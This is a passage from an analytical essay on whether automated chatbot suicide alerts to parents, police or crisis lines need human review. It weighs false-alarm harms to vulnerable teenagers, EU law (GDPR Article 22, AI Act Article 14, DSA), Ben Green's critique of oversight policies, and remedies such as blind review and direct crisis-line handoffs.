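The review itself has a drawback, because a stranger reads 90 harmless conversations to find ten real cases. If each reading subtracts one point, waiting is worth 1.75 points when false alarms do little harm and only 0.4 when they do a lot. The drawback is greater on a busy night, since every extra review delays the next one.

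The formula also assumes that parents respond to the tenth alert as they did to the first. Only one in ten unreviewed alerts would be real, compared with about 47% of reviewed alerts, and parents would learn to ignore the unreviewed ones. If the false alarms made parents half as likely to respond usefully, an immediate alert would be worth only 0.5 even when the harm from a false alarm is set at 5, and waiting would be better.

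Lost trust could reverse the result too. Suppose automatic alerts made some of the people in danger stop writing anything the software could flag, while reviewed alerts didn't. If false alarms do little harm, waiting becomes the better policy once about 28% of the people in danger have stopped. A company would find this hard to notice, because the software can't flag what people no longer write, and the drop in cases could look like success.

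### Who bears the false alarms

The harm from false alarms can be very unequal even when it averages 5 units. If a false alarm does 2 units of harm to 95% of teenagers and 62 units to the other 5%, the average is 5. Most families have an awkward conversation, while one teenager in twenty suffers more than twelve times the average harm.

Children with abusive parents are the clearest example. An alert tells the abuser that the child has been talking, and the abuser may punish the child or take away the phone. Even a correct alert can do this damage, so telling real alarms from false ones doesn't protect these children. Suppose one real case in ten involves an unsafe parent, and an alert in those cases does 50 points of harm instead of 100 points of good. The average benefit falls only from 100 to 85, and acting at once still scores 4.0 when false alarms do little harm. A company that looked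 only at that score would keep the policy and continue to harm these children.

LGBTQ teenagers face a related risk, because an alert can out them to an unsupportive family, as one of Gaggle's reportedly did in Durham. Leaving the transcript out of an alert helps a little, but a worried parent will ask what is wrong, and answering honestly may out the teenager. These teenagers also have higher rates of suicidal thinking than their classmates, so a company can't protect them by leaving them out of the system.

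Letting teenagers choose an adult other than a parent, as adults can with Trusted Contact, would reduce both risks. The company could also ask before a crisis whether anyone at home would be unsafe to tell. An abusive parent who controls the account could interfere with either arrangement, and other parents would object that they had a right to know. A reviewer reading the conversation might catch some unsafe cases, but only when the child has said something about home.

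For other people, including some of the minority groups that the 988 policy mentions, the danger is the police. Someone in a psychiatric crisis may react badly to officers who arrive unannounced. A chatbot company usually can't tell what kind of responder a town will send, so it can't easily estimate *C* before it makes the call. Gaggle says people screen its alerts, but the alerts still led to involuntary hospitalisations in Polk County, which suggests that human review alone doesn't keep responses mild.

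People who stop confiding lose something even though they never receive an alert. The Oklahoma teenager who stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop may have lost very little, but someone in an abusive home loses much more by giving up the one place where they could describe the abuse.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires the decision. Another law can also authorise such decisions.

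An automatic call to the police would very likely count as significant, a helpline banner wouldn't, and a text to a parent falls in between. The article is even stricter about sensitive data, including health data. A company may use such data for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The article has no exception for emergencies, so a company that wanted to send automatic suicide alerts in the EU would probably need the user's consent in advance or a new law.

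Adding a token reviewer may not be enough to comply. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing an automated score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, a company whose reviewers approve nearly every flag could still be making automated decisions.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A draft from the member states dropped that proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that regards Article 22 as a key safeguard. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the data part of the package had not yet reached negotiations between Parliament and the governments in mid-October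 2026. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing Article 22 stays in force until the two sides agree on a text.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended this year, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border control.

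These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a new timetable took effect on 27 July 2026. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The same amendments reworded companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Companies now have less to prove, although Cooley notes that the substance of the duty remains.

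Article 14 may not apply to the systems that matter most here. The high-risk list includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets the order for sending responders, so it could cover a crisis service's triage software. But it doesn't mention chatbots that look for signs of suicide or cover ordinary content moderation.

The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically but requires human judgment later, if a user complains. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The complaint process protects someone whose account a platform has wrongly suspended, but it is far too slow for a person in a crisis.

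All three laws mainly protect people from what a machine does to them, but none sets a deadline for a reviewer to help someone the machine has correctly flagged.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these often make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests people mostly can't. The policies also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing it and blame that person when something goes wrong.

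On this view, Article 22 encourages rubber-stamping because it restricts only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation can easily avoid it by adding a person who changes nothing. The later SCHUFA ruling weakens this criticism but doesn't remove it, since a regulator would still have to prove that the reviewer had no real influence. Workload makes the problem worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

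In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise a similar doubt about the law. They argue that it concentrates on the companies that build AI systems, and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. They also expect the duty to enable awareness of this bias to be hard to enforce. The flight-simulator experiments partly support them, because training people about automation bias didn't reduce their omission errors.

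Green probably goes too far if he means that people can never do this job. Allegheny County's call workers caught many cases in which the risk score was too low, and Cerebral's specialists rejected a third of the flags they read. Both groups had good information about each case, and neither had to get through hundreds of cases a day. So a law should require evidence that a particular kind of review works, which is close to what Green himself proposes. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that its form of human oversight is effective. The public would then review and approve the agency's plan before the agency could start.

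Green's proposal concerns governments and would need some changes for a chatbot company. A regulator could ask OpenAI how many test cases its reviewers judge correctly and how many of its alerts arrive in time. But requiring proof before launch would be risky, because the chatbot is already talking to people in crisis. Banning parent alerts until someone had tested them properly could leave those people with only the chatbot's reply. It would make more sense to allow the alerts temporarily, with a deadline for publishing results.

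### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One inexpensive remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Green finds that this can help, and in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, hiding the AI's estimate in uncertain cases barely reduced accuracy. Crisis reviewers can't be fully independent, though, because they know the software flagged the conversation. A company could mix in unflagged conversations, but strangers would then read more private chats. Hiding the score and the highlighted phrase until the reviewer has decided is a reasonable compromise and needs no extra staff.

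The evidence for second readers is weaker. Two-person crews in the simulator made as many errors as people working alone, probably because both members saw the same cue. If two reviewers judged independently, the benefit would depend on how the company combined their answers. The table uses the earlier example, in which each reviewer approves 80% of real cases and 10% of false ones, and assumes that both read at the same time.

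| Rule for sending an alert | Real cases approved | False alarms approved | Value if a false alarm costs 5 | Value if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 80% | 10% | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| Either of two approves | 96% | 19% | 2.99 | 0.42 |
| Both approve | 64% | 1% | 2.52 | 2.38 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree makes sense for police visits, where false alarms do serious harm. For a text to a parent, a second reviewer adds very little under either rule and uses twice the capacity. If the second reviewer has to wait for the first to finish, and that delay cuts the share of cases where there is still time to act from 40% to below about 25%, one reviewer is better even for police visits.

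The evidence for planted test cases is stronger. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, they improved detection as well as measuring it, and airports already use them. The participants were students looking for letters, so a company would have to check that the improvement carries over to reviewing conversations. Planted cases improve the quality of reviews but don't speed them up.

When there is the least time to act, the most promising remedy is to connect the user directly to a crisis line. No reviewer has to decide anything first, and the user can decline the call. The 988 line answers calls in about half a minute on average. Research on warm handoffs is also encouraging, but it covered adolescent patients whose provider made the introduction. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a stranger's offer in a chat window, and many people say they don't want to be passed to a person at all.

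A company could test this fairly easily by showing half of the flagged users a phone number and the other half a button that connects them to a counselor at once, then counting how many in each group speak to one. Both groups would be offered help, so the trial would raise fewer ethical problems than withholding an alert. The crisis line would first have to agree and have enough staff, because a button that leads to a long wait could be worse than a phone number.

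Automatically ending a chat is just as fast, but there is little evidence that it helps. OpenAI's plan to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence could stop ChatGPT from helping someone plan an attack. But the user can open another chatbot, and OpenAI's reviewers would then see nothing more of the user's plans.

Ending the conversation is much riskier when the user is suicidal. Adam Raine's parents also asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm. Refusing to discuss methods would prevent the same harm without cutting the person off. Anthropic took a different approach from OpenAI in 2025, when it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive chats. It told them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, so that the chatbot could still respond.
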